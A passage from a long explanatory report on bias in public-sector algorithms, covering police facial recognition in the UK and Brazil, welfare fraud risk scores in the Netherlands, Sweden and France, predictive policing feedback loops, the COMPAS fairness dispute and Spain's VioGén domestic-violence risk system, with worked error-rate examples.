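| Transgender people in Brazil | Comparison with an old photograph | Quality of service, then allocative | One documented case, no error rates | Another way to prove identity; tests with volunteers |
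| Shelter residents who are not refugees | Ranking rule | Allocative | Simulated: 4.4% housed against 5.5% | Weighted shares or more housing |
| Non-binary people | Design of the test data | Representational | Documented: the UK face test used only "female" and "male" | Self-described gender and a larger sample |
| Gay and transgender patients | Inference from medical notes | Interpersonal | Plausible risk, no measured rate | Ask for consent instead of inferring |

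The evidence column separates measured harms from plausible ones. The stage column helps match the remedy to the cause, since a more accurate algorithm would not reduce a gap caused by a ranking rule. Assessors should also be able to add rows for harms that fit none of the five types. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that any classification directs attention to some problems and away from others.

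### What a table leaves out

A more basic objection is that subgroup statistics reduce intersectionality to a table of personal characteristics and leave out institutions. Crenshaw's argument was about what an employer and the courts did to Black women. A table records only that a person is "Black" and "female", and adding more characteristics doesn't show what institutions did to her.

The British test gives this objection some support. The laboratory found that the choice of whom to search for could affect who came up by mistake more than the algorithm's bias did. Both that choice and whose photographs are in the database depend on police work outside the software. A force could equalise every cell in the table and still search mostly for people from the same few neighbourhoods.

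The categories are also open to dispute. The test covered three broad ethnic groups and two genders, and the results had no separate row for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity. Tomasev and colleagues point out that many censuses had no category for multiracial people until relatively recently.

The reply is that the table still exposed a harm that officials could otherwise have overlooked. The overall false match rate was 2.7%, and that figure alone would not have led anyone to ask about Black women. A table also gives outsiders specific figures to check and cite in a complaint, which a general statement about structures of power may not provide.

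But exposing a harm doesn't stop it. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced it. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. Some of those leads may have been correct, so the complaint had some basis. But the public had no part in the decision because it did not see the laboratory's figures until December 2025.

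After publication, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test said that the department had bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and that police had reissued their training and guidance. The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s coverage, they found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and that they needed other evidence before acting on it.

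## What went wrong in welfare and benefits systems?

An error rate is only as reliable as the record of who broke the rules, and benefit agencies get that record from their own past investigations. No agency can investigate everyone it pays, so many use a fraud-risk score to choose whom to investigate. A model calculates the score from how closely a person resembles those who broke the rules before.

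### How old investigations become a new score

Developers collect the files of people the agency has investigated and label each file by whether the investigator found a breach. Software then looks for characteristics that tend to go with a breach. The developers have no label for anyone the agency never investigated.

The way cases are chosen for investigation can distort a risk score even if every investigator is honest. In a hypothetical city, 20% of women and 20% of men on benefits have broken a rule. Random checks therefore find a breach in 20% of cases, while investigations prompted by anonymous tips find one in 50%. Neighbours report women more often, so the investigated cases show a higher breach rate for women than for men.

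| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated after a tip | 150 | 50 |
| Of these, in breach | 75 | 25 |
| Investigated at random | 50 | 150 |
| Of these, in breach | 10 | 30 |
| Breach rate in the files | 42.5% | 27.5% |

A model trained on these files will treat being a woman as a sign of fraud. If the city then investigates more women and adds the results to the files, the next model will learn the same pattern.

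The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found conditions in Rotterdam that could produce this kind of distortion. The city's files came from random checks, tips and campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the files had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. The files included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age was the model's most important variable, and being young raised the score.

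The label also did not distinguish fraud from honest mistakes. This helps to explain how 21% of recipients could be in breach when fraud accounted for only an estimated 0.2% of benefit spending. A Dutch broadcaster made that estimate in 2016, according to a WIRED report republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

### Childcare benefits and SyRI

The Dutch tax authorities introduced a risk model for childcare benefits in 2013. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) reports that "non-Dutch nationality" was one of its criteria, so foreign nationals were more likely to be investigated. The model also adjusted itself over time and came to focus on lower-income households. Officials treated many parents harshly for small errors or missing paperwork, and some for nothing at all.

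Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, faced false accusations of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many families fell into debt, and the Dutch government resigned in January 2021.

It is still unclear how much of this harm the model caused, because officials also chose whom to investigate in other ways. Removing nationality from the model would have changed who faced the harsh rules, but not the rules themselves. An assessor would have needed to ask what nationality shows about whether a childcare claim is correct, and what happens to a family that makes a small mistake.

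SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch national system for identifying possible welfare fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) cites the UN's expert on extreme poverty, who considered this one of the first times any court had stopped a digital welfare system on human rights grounds.

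Equal error rates would not have answered that objection. The useful question was whether the fraud SyRI could be expected to find justified the intrusion into people's data. The Dutch IAMA, which appeared a year after the judgment, includes this question in its balancing stage.

Fixed rules can do comparable damage without AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme used rigid rules to check the income that benefit recipients reported, and it wrongly accused about 400,000 people. Amnesty International cites at least two documented suicides. Before launch, officials could have tested the rules on a few hundred files where they already knew whether the person owed money, to see how often the rules produced a false debt.

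### Rotterdam

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. PS News (2023) describes the investigation of one of them, a woman it calls Imane. Investigators pressed her to log in to her bank account in front of them. When she refused, they suspended her benefits until she sent the right statements two days later.

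Lighthouse Reports spent almost two years obtaining the system. The city handed over the code and eventually the model, but refused to release the training data. It then accidentally disclosed much of that data in the file for a set of charts.

The model used 315 variables, including sex, neighbourhood, relationship history and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The Rainforest Journalism Fund notes that race and ethnicity were not among them. But about 20 variables concerned language, and these could act as proxies.

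To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data. They listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and left all other details unchanged. They then ran both copies through the model and counted how many people crossed the high-risk threshold. They did the same for language and for invented profiles that combined several characteristics.

| Comparison | Relative chance of a high-risk score |
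|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Mothers in financial difficulty and men with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

The last two rows change several traits at once, so they don't isolate the effect of sex and origin, but they do show how far moderate differences can add up for one person. All four rows show who got a high score, not whether the score was wrong, because the journalists did not have the results of the investigations. Some of the gap could reflect real differences in rule-breaking, or where investigators had looked hardest.

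The model did not perform very well either. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than random selection. If accuracy here means the share of investigations that find a breach, the model would have raised that share from 21% to about 32%, and about two thirds of the people it selected would still have done nothing wrong.

Rotterdam's code contained a script to test whether the high-risk group had too many people of a particular sex or age, or from a particular district. The city confirmed it had not used the script, though it says similar internal checks later found bias it could not remove. The city paused the model in 2021, after external auditors warned of biased results and found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them.

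The city had the model and the data, so before launch it could have run this test itself by comparing the scores of two copies of a person's record that differed only in sex or Dutch proficiency. If one copy scored higher, the city could then have asked whether anyone could justify the difference.

### Sweden and France

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency has given benefit applicants risk scores since at least 2013. Journalists could measure wrongful suspicion because they had aggregate data on how investigations ended. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* found that women and people with a foreign background were over-represented among those the model flagged. Even among applicants who had made no mistakes, the model flagged women more often than men, and people with a foreign background more often than those with a Swedish background. It also wrongly flagged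 people with below-median incomes more often than those with higher incomes, and people without a degree more often than graduates.

Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that the model was also largely ineffective at identifying men and rich people. The agency had a procedure for ensuring equal treatment, but Lighthouse Reports considered it self-serving and loose enough to permit broad discrimination. Sweden's data protection authority intervened from June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model. The agency could have checked more than a decade earlier how often the model flagged innocent women and innocent men, and made the same comparison by origin.

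France's family benefits fund, CNAF, scores recipients of family and housing benefits, whose households include 32 million people. According to Amnesty International, the score rises for people who have a low income, are unemployed, live in a disadvantaged area or work while disabled. An internal study in 2025 found that the model had discriminatory effects. Campaigners obtained the study and submitted it in their case before France's highest administrative court. CNAF published the model's current code in January 2026. A useful test before launch would have been to check how a disabled recipient's score changed when she found a job.

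### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and tried to avoid these mistakes. When someone applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether to send the application to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check would take over the first screening. The city hoped this would lead to fewer investigations, with a higher share finding a real problem, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

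The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out sex, nationality and postcode. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for the system, lists a data protection assessment and an IAMA among the checks it went through.

Amsterdam also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports persuaded the city to run tests on its behalf and published these results for the first version of the model.

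| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not be (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off by that measure and 70% worse off by the false positive rate. Dutch applicants were worse off by the measure in the last row.

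The gap in the second row is smaller than in the third because staff had labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch applications as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. That left fewer non-Dutch people for the model to flag by mistake. The city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the measure it chose could have hidden some of the caseworkers' bias.

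In a trial without consequences for applicants, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western nationality, and men 14% more often than women.

The team corrected for nationality by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to the files of non-Western applicants who deserved investigation and more to the files of those who did not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap almost disappeared on the chosen measure.

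But the gap in the last row of the table grew. Groups with different base rates generally cannot be equal on every measure, as with the invented districts of North and South. The correction also widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city did not notice because it had not checked results for parents.

### The clients' council and the critics

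The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, the council objected that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to find a few irregular applications was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control. The council estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

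The developers removed age and some other variables and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, but they did not stop the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. That may be true of some members, but the objection about proportionality did not depend on emotion, and changing the variables could not resolve it.

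Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, also pointed out that reweighting by nationality might help migrants as a whole and still leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in certain districts. The results that Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports covered eight characteristics one at a time, so they could not show whether this had happened.

### The live pilot

The city tested the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. It told the elected city council only in March of that year. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

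openresearch.amsterdam gives a kinder account, in which the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' version comes with more detail, but it rests on figures that the city calculated and could not fully reproduce. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. If they did not, the city had no direct comparison between model and staff.

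It may be fair to call the bias results "inconclusive". If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, the women's rate would be 22% higher. But the margin of error on that 3.3-point gap would be about 3.6 points, so chance alone could explain it.

The extra investigations have a simpler explanation in the training data. More than half of the training files were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on these proportions will flag too many people unless developers raise the threshold. Before going live, the team could have run the model on old applications from an ordinary month and counted how many people it flagged.

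The team wanted another 12 months to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot instead, because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the assessment fail or work?

Amsterdam's approach worked in the sense that the city looked for bias, found it twice and abandoned the system after a few months, whereas Rotterdam used its model for about four years. Amsterdam also gave outsiders enough material to find a problem involving parents that its own staff had missed.

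The written assessments and approvals have a weaker record, as none of them stopped the project. Residents could read in the register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, and that it chose cases better than staff did. Lighthouse Reports' pilot results support neither claim. The people most likely to be investigated advised against the system 20 months before the alderman reached the same conclusion.

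The testing worked better than the procedure for deciding whether to test at all. Officials used the council's advice on improving the model but set aside its advice on whether to have one. The IAMA requires a team to stop if a system is not necessary, and necessity should have been hard to show with a fraud rate of about 3%. A city could strengthen this requirement by having someone outside the project judge necessity, and by writing down before a pilot which results would end it.

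### Were the caseworkers any fairer?

Agencies that use risk scores often defend them by saying that people choose badly too. Amsterdam has evidence of this because it ran the same bias test on its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. Few agencies test their staff this way before introducing a model.

The city went back to that process when it dropped Smart Check. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". As of June 2025, Amsterdam had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the finding, because the council had always said that the existing system discriminated.

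The defence is a good reason to measure bias in both models and caseworkers, but it doesn't show that a model is fairer. The first version of Smart Check was more biased than the caseworkers overall. The evidence also comes from one city, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026) points out that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are still rare. Random checks are a third option. They find fewer breaches, but they spread the burden evenly and make it possible to measure how common breaches are.

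Public agencies also argue that they can't manage without some automated selection. In the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), a letter to parliament, ministers report the agencies' view that automated selection lets them direct limited staff to the files that need attention, and that a member of staff always examines a file before anyone takes a decision. But the ministers concede that testing for discrimination is not yet routine, and that agencies do not tell people in their decisions when risk selection played a part. People who don't know about the selection can hardly challenge it. Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk profiling in social security altogether.

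De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Agencies tend to count money paid to ineligible people more carefully than benefits that eligible people never receive.

### Sisbén and the poor people above the line

Colombia's Sisbén, like Chile's Alerta Niñez, is officially a way to offer help. It scores people on how well off they are in order to find those in poverty, and each social programme sets a cut-off that determines who can apply. This can exclude poor people even when nobody suspects them of wrongdoing.

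Suppose 300 of 1,000 households are poor and a programme has room for 300. If 240 poor households and 60 others score below the cut-off, the score has classified 88% of all households correctly, but one poor household in five gets nothing. A woman who has just separated from her husband might be excluded if her score still reflects the solid house and furniture that his wages paid for.

Amnesty International gives no figures for how many poor Colombians Sisbén excludes. The government could find out by using an independent income survey to identify poor households, then checking how many of them score above the cut-off and how long it takes them to get a new score.

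The fourth version of Sisbén, launched in 2021, added checks on the people it classifies. It compares their answers with public and private databases to look for inconsistencies, and it includes risk profiles. A family can now lose help because its score is too high or because its records don't match, and an assessment needs to count these exclusions separately.

People who fall below the cut-off and receive benefits can also be harmed. The Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma studied Families in Action, a cash programme for people in poverty, and found that its monitoring and use of data enforced gender stereotypes and reduced the independence of the women who relied on it.

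## What must be assessed in policing and the courts?

Place-based predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, so that commanders can decide where to send officers. It learns from police records of places that officers have already patrolled, just as welfare agencies build risk scores from people they have already investigated. Offences that officers mostly discover themselves, such as drug dealing, are recorded only if an officer was there.

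### How patrols create their own evidence

Suppose two districts, East and West, have the same amount of drug dealing, and a patrol finds one offence per shift in either one. An old campaign left 60 records in East and 40 in West. The force has 100 shifts a month, and the software assigns 80 of them to the district with more records.

| | Shifts in East | Shifts in West | Total records, East | Total records, West | East's share |
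|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Month 1 | 80 | 20 | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| Month 2 | 80 | 20 | 220 | 80 | 73% |
| Month 3 | 80 | 20 | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Month 12 | 80 | 20 | 1,020 | 280 | 78% |

After a year, East seems to have more than three times as much crime as West, although every record describes a real offence. If the police instead divided shifts in proportion to the records, East's share would stay at 60% indefinitely. The error would not grow, but new data would never correct it.

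Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a mathematical model to prove why such loops occur. They also found that crime reports from residents weaken the loop but do not remove it. In the example, if residents of each district report another 50 offences a month, East's share settles near 65% instead of 80%.

Their remedy changes only the data that go into the software. A similar, simple correction is to count offences per shift. Officers found 80 offences in 80 shifts in East and 20 in 20 shifts in West, so the two rates are equal. A force can do this only if it records where its officers spend their time.

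How much this matters in a real city depends on the offence. Victims report many burglaries, so burglary records depend less on patrols than drug records do. But people who distrust the police or fear deportation may not report crimes, so reports have gaps too.

The best-known American case is PredPol, a commercial forecasting system. According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that it would flag predominantly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots. New arrests there would then become training data. An assessor who examines only decisions about individuals will miss this, because the software scores places. The assessor needs to know what share of the records comes from patrols, how many hours officers spend in each district, and what they do to the people they meet there.

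### Why a score cannot be fair by every measure

Courts use scores for individuals, often to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In the invented districts of North and South, precision was equal but false positive rates differed. A short calculation shows why groups with different base rates generally have some gap of this kind.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 defendants each. In group A, 50% will reoffend, and in group B, 30% will. In both groups, the score misses 30% of the people who reoffend, and 70% of those it flags do reoffend.

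| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged, if precision is 70% | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 90 ÷ 700 = 13% |

The same steps work for any numbers. Let *p* be the base rate, *m* the share of reoffenders the score misses and *v* its precision. Among *N* people, the score correctly flags *pN*(1 − *m*). Correct flags are a share *v* of all flags, so there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives:

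False positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If precision (*v*) and the share of reoffenders missed (*m*) are the same for both groups but the base rate (*p*) is not, the false positive rates must differ. A court could lower group A's rate to 13% and keep precision at 70%, but the score would then miss 70% of that group's reoffenders. To reach 13% while still missing only 30%, the flags for group A would have to be about 84% precise, which would take a better predictor for that group than for the other. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes that "you can't have it all" unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

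### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) recounts that ProPublica found many more false positives and far fewer missed cases among Black defendants than among white ones. The company that made COMPAS replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups.

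Both sides had described the data correctly. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, showed that the imbalance followed from the equal reliability. The 2016 version of her paper gives recorded reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates, and if the tool is equally precise and misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups, her formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap.

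*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution. Its method adjusts the Broward County scores so that they still match the reoffending rates in both groups, while a summary label of "high" or "low" risk has the same error rates in each. But if the label's error rates are equal and the groups' reoffending rates are not, "high risk" must still mean a greater chance of reoffending in one group than in the other.

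Some philosophers think ProPublica chose the wrong measure. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as the test of fairness, and points out that base rates differ far more between men and women than between races. A court that equalised false positive rates between men and women would probably have to use a lower threshold for women, and so detain some women it would have released had they been men.

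The reply is that the base rates come from police data, so heavier patrols in Black neighbourhoods may explain part of the 12-point gap. Equal precision would then mean that the score predicts arrests equally well, which is a weaker claim than that it predicts crime equally well.

So an assessor has to choose a measure based on what happens to the people flagged, and defend that choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false positive rates matter most for detention, because each false positive is a person held who would not have offended. For a screening test that leads only to further review, equal rates of missed cases may matter more. The assessor should still publish the other measures, since they show who is worse off because of the choice. Changing the consequence of a high score can also help more than adjusting the score. If a high score led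 to a reminder about a court date instead of jail, a false positive would do the defendant very little harm.

### What the Bridges judgment required

Error rates must be measured before an assessor can choose between them. Nobody had measured them for South Wales Police's live facial recognition, which compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, when Edward Bridges challenged it. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty.

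The force completed an equality impact assessment in April 2017, before its trial of the system, and never did another. A lower court accepted this because nothing at the time suggested that this particular software was biased. The Court of Appeal said this reasoning put "the cart before the horse". A public authority has to take reasonable steps to find out what it does not know, and that duty continues while it is trialling a system.

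The police did offer some evidence. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 102 | 188 |
| False alerts | 84 (82%) | 124 (66%) |

About 98% of both the true and the false alerts concerned people he classed as "white north European", and he concluded that he had seen no bias. The judges replied that he did not know who had walked past the cameras without setting off an alert. If 10,000 women and 10,000 men had passed, the system would have wrongly flagged 0.8% of the women and 1.2% of the men. If 5,000 women and 15,000 men had passed, the figures would be 1.7% and 0.8%. The force could not recover the real numbers because, to protect people's privacy, it deleted the data of those who did not match. A separate test with volunteers, like the one the National Physical Laboratory later ran on other police software, avoids that problem.

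The force also relied on a human check, in which two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree before anyone approached a member of the public. The court did not accept this "human failsafe" as a substitute for testing, partly because people also misidentify faces. The supplier said its training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but would not release the details for reasons of commercial secrecy. The judges found this understandable, but said the police still had to satisfy themselves that the software had no unacceptable bias.

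The judgment has limits. The court did not find that the software was biased, and it said the equality duty concerns process, not outcome. A force that tests its software, finds a difference and considers it rigorously may still decide to go ahead. In 2024, police chiefs restored a lower threshold for searches of custody photographs when they already knew about the bias.

The judges also rejected the argument that the trial was disproportionate. They considered the effect on Bridges negligible, and said that a slight effect does not count for more because it falls on many people. An impact assessment has to consider the combined effect, because a small risk for each passer-by can add up to many wrongful stops in one community.

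### Facial recognition arrests in Brazil

Brazilian police use facial recognition on a much larger scale. In *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, Pablo Nunes counted 442 projects that could be used to watch 87 million people. Nunes coordinates CESeC, a public security research centre in Rio de Janeiro.

CESeC identified 184 arrests in 2019, and more than 90% of the people arrested were Black, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. The centre found 509 arrests between 2019 and 2022, but Nunes believes the real number is much higher.

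This figure shows who bears the consequences of the technology, but not how often the software is wrong. It also depends on where police install cameras and whom the courts have put on wanted lists. Brasil de Fato reports that Bahia, a state where most residents are Black or of mixed race, accounted for 51.7% of the 151 arrests that researchers found between June and October 2019. Most of those arrested were small-scale drug dealers, so earlier choices in drug policing affect whom the camera system identifies.

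A report by CESeC and the federal public defenders found that more than half of police stops prompted by facial recognition involved the wrong person, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). The precision of those stops, as defined above, was therefore below 50%. The figure is not broken down by race, so we can't tell from it whether Black people were stopped in error more often than others. To find out, an assessor would need the numbers of faces scanned, alerts, stops and mistaken stops for each group.

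The state of Sergipe suspended its military police's use of facial recognition after officers wrongly stopped a Black man named Bastos and he described the experience on social media. Elsewhere, officials justify the technology by its use in catching fugitives. *Reconhecimento Facial* (Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), written by members of Rio's military police, examines how effective it is in arresting them. Catching fugitives is a benefit, but a system can catch many of them and still make most of its mistakes on one group. Use of the technology has continued to expand, and Rio Grande do Sul launched a programme called RS Atento in April 2026. *Reconhecimento facial e racismo estrutural* (Silva and Corrêa) examines the programme's possible risks from the perspective of structural racism.

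### When the worst error is a missed case

A man stopped by mistake in Rio is harmed by a false positive, but for a woman who tells the police that her partner has beaten her, the harmful error is usually a false negative, in which the system rates her danger as low and he attacks her again. In Spain, police score that danger with VioGén, a system the interior ministry launched in 2007 and which is used everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country.

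An officer records which risk indicators are present, such as weapons, death threats, extreme jealousy or the man's suicidal thoughts. The software multiplies each indicator by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk level. Police must then provide the protection set for that level. Officers can raise the level but not lower it, which suits a setting where missing a case is worse than overestimating the risk.

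Since 2019, a second scale has estimated the risk of homicide. If it flags a case, the system alerts the judge and recommends further evaluation. According to the developers' figures, quoted in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), the scale caught 84% of homicide cases and wrongly flagged 40% of the others, so that 19% of the cases it flagged were homicide cases.

That precision implies a sample in which about one case in ten was a homicide. In the first half of 2021, there were 21 killings and 70,723 police reports, or about 30 killings per 100,000 reports. If the error rates stayed the same, for every 100,000 reports the scale would flag about 25 of the 30 women who were killed and about 40,000 others. This may be acceptable when a flag leads to another evaluation, because missing a woman in danger is much worse than checking one who is not. But if the police have only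 enough specialists for a few thousand evaluations, most flags will achieve little.

### What the auditors found

Eticas, the consultancy that also audited Chile's Alerta Niñez, offered the ministry a free internal audit. That audit did not go ahead, so Eticas conducted an external one with the Ana Bella Foundation, a survivors' organisation. They used public court records on 126 women who had gone to the police before being killed by a partner or former partner between 2009 and 2019. Only 55 (44%) had received a protection order.

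| | Killed after reporting | Had a protection order |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish women | 80 | 34 (43%) |
| Foreign women | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Women with children | 100 | 48 (48%) |
| Women without children | 21 | 6 (29%) |
| Aged 54 or under | 111 | 50 (45%) |
| Aged 55 or over | 14 | 5 (36%) |

The data do not firmly support Eticas's conclusion that the system systematically gave women without children lower scores. The margin of error on the 19-point gap is about 22 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Judges grant protection orders, so the figures measure the courts' decisions as well as the algorithm, as the auditors acknowledge. Women whose protection worked are missing from the data, which makes the share of women protected look lower than it was. The table also cannot show how combined groups, such as older migrant women, fared.

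The auditors also interviewed 31 women, and more than 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock, right after an attack, and 35% had never learned their risk level. The foundation recruited the women through its own network, so these percentages may not hold for other women. One migrant woman said that police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. Police in another city accepted it, and the system rated her risk as high.

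VioGén's statistics do not count a woman as a false negative if the police turn her away. About 73% of the women killed in the regions the auditors studied had not reported their partner beforehand. Undocumented women who report violence can face deportation proceedings if the court does not confirm it. An assessment that begins with the questionnaire would miss women who are turned away or do not report, however accurate the score is.

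### The ministry's defence and the changes since

The ministry defends VioGén. "If it weren't for this, we would have more homicides," Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create the system, said in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). This may well be true, since the system gives every police station the same questions and sets a minimum response. But it is hard to prove, because it would be unethical to leave a comparison group of women without protection.

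Eticas also objected that the developers had considered police resources when setting the cut-offs between levels, so a woman's level depended partly on those resources. It warned that funding cuts would directly reduce women's chances of protection. However, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the ministry's current protocol, states that the cut-offs do not change as the system operates and that the system uses no machine learning. A budget cut would therefore not automatically lower a woman's score, though it could weaken her protection.

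The ministry replaced the software with VioGén-2 in October 2024, and the new protocol took effect in mid-2025. It abolished the lowest level, "no apreciado" (no risk detected), which had covered about 45% of active cases in 2021. The ministry conceded that some women at that level were later assaulted, some of them seriously. Everyone now starts at "low". This describes the risk more accurately, but it makes women safer only if they also receive stronger protection. Officers must also now tell each woman her level and the main reasons for it, which addresses one of the auditors' complaints. Spain in English (2025) reports that the ministry described the overhaul as a scheduled update.

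The regional government of Madrid says that three of the last four women killed there since October 2025 were rated low risk, and it wants the ministry to review the questionnaires. Four cases are too few to judge a national system. Even a good risk score would leave many deaths at the lower levels, because almost all cases are rated there. Europa Press' *Interior sitúa en 106.992 los casos activos por violencia de género* (2026) reports that only 1,046 of the 106,992 active cases are rated high or extreme risk. Even if the women in those cases were 50 times as likely to be killed as the rest, about two thirds of the killings would be among the rest.

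A better test would take all the women whose partners attacked them again and compare how many in each group the system had rated low risk. Outsiders can't run this test without the ministry's data, which is still hard to get. In November 2026, Spain's Transparency Council gave the ministry ten days to disclose the technical incidents in both versions of the system (Sánchez, 2026, *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*).

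The questionnaire is about to change again. The women and lawyers Eticas consulted thought it undervalued psychological abuse. On 1 December 2026 the interior minister announced a new assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control (RTVE, *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"*, 2026). The ministry prepared it after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, but *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the next government will have to put it into use.

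## What must be assessed in schools and health services?

Spanish police use VioGén to predict further violence, which their protection is meant to prevent. In schools and hospitals, the outcome that matters, such as health or learning, is harder to record, so developers often choose a target (the outcome a model learns to predict) that is already in a database. Error rates compare predictions with this recorded target, so a model can have low error rates for every group and still direct help to the wrong people.

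### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs more appointments and extra attention from nurses. Places in these programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year.

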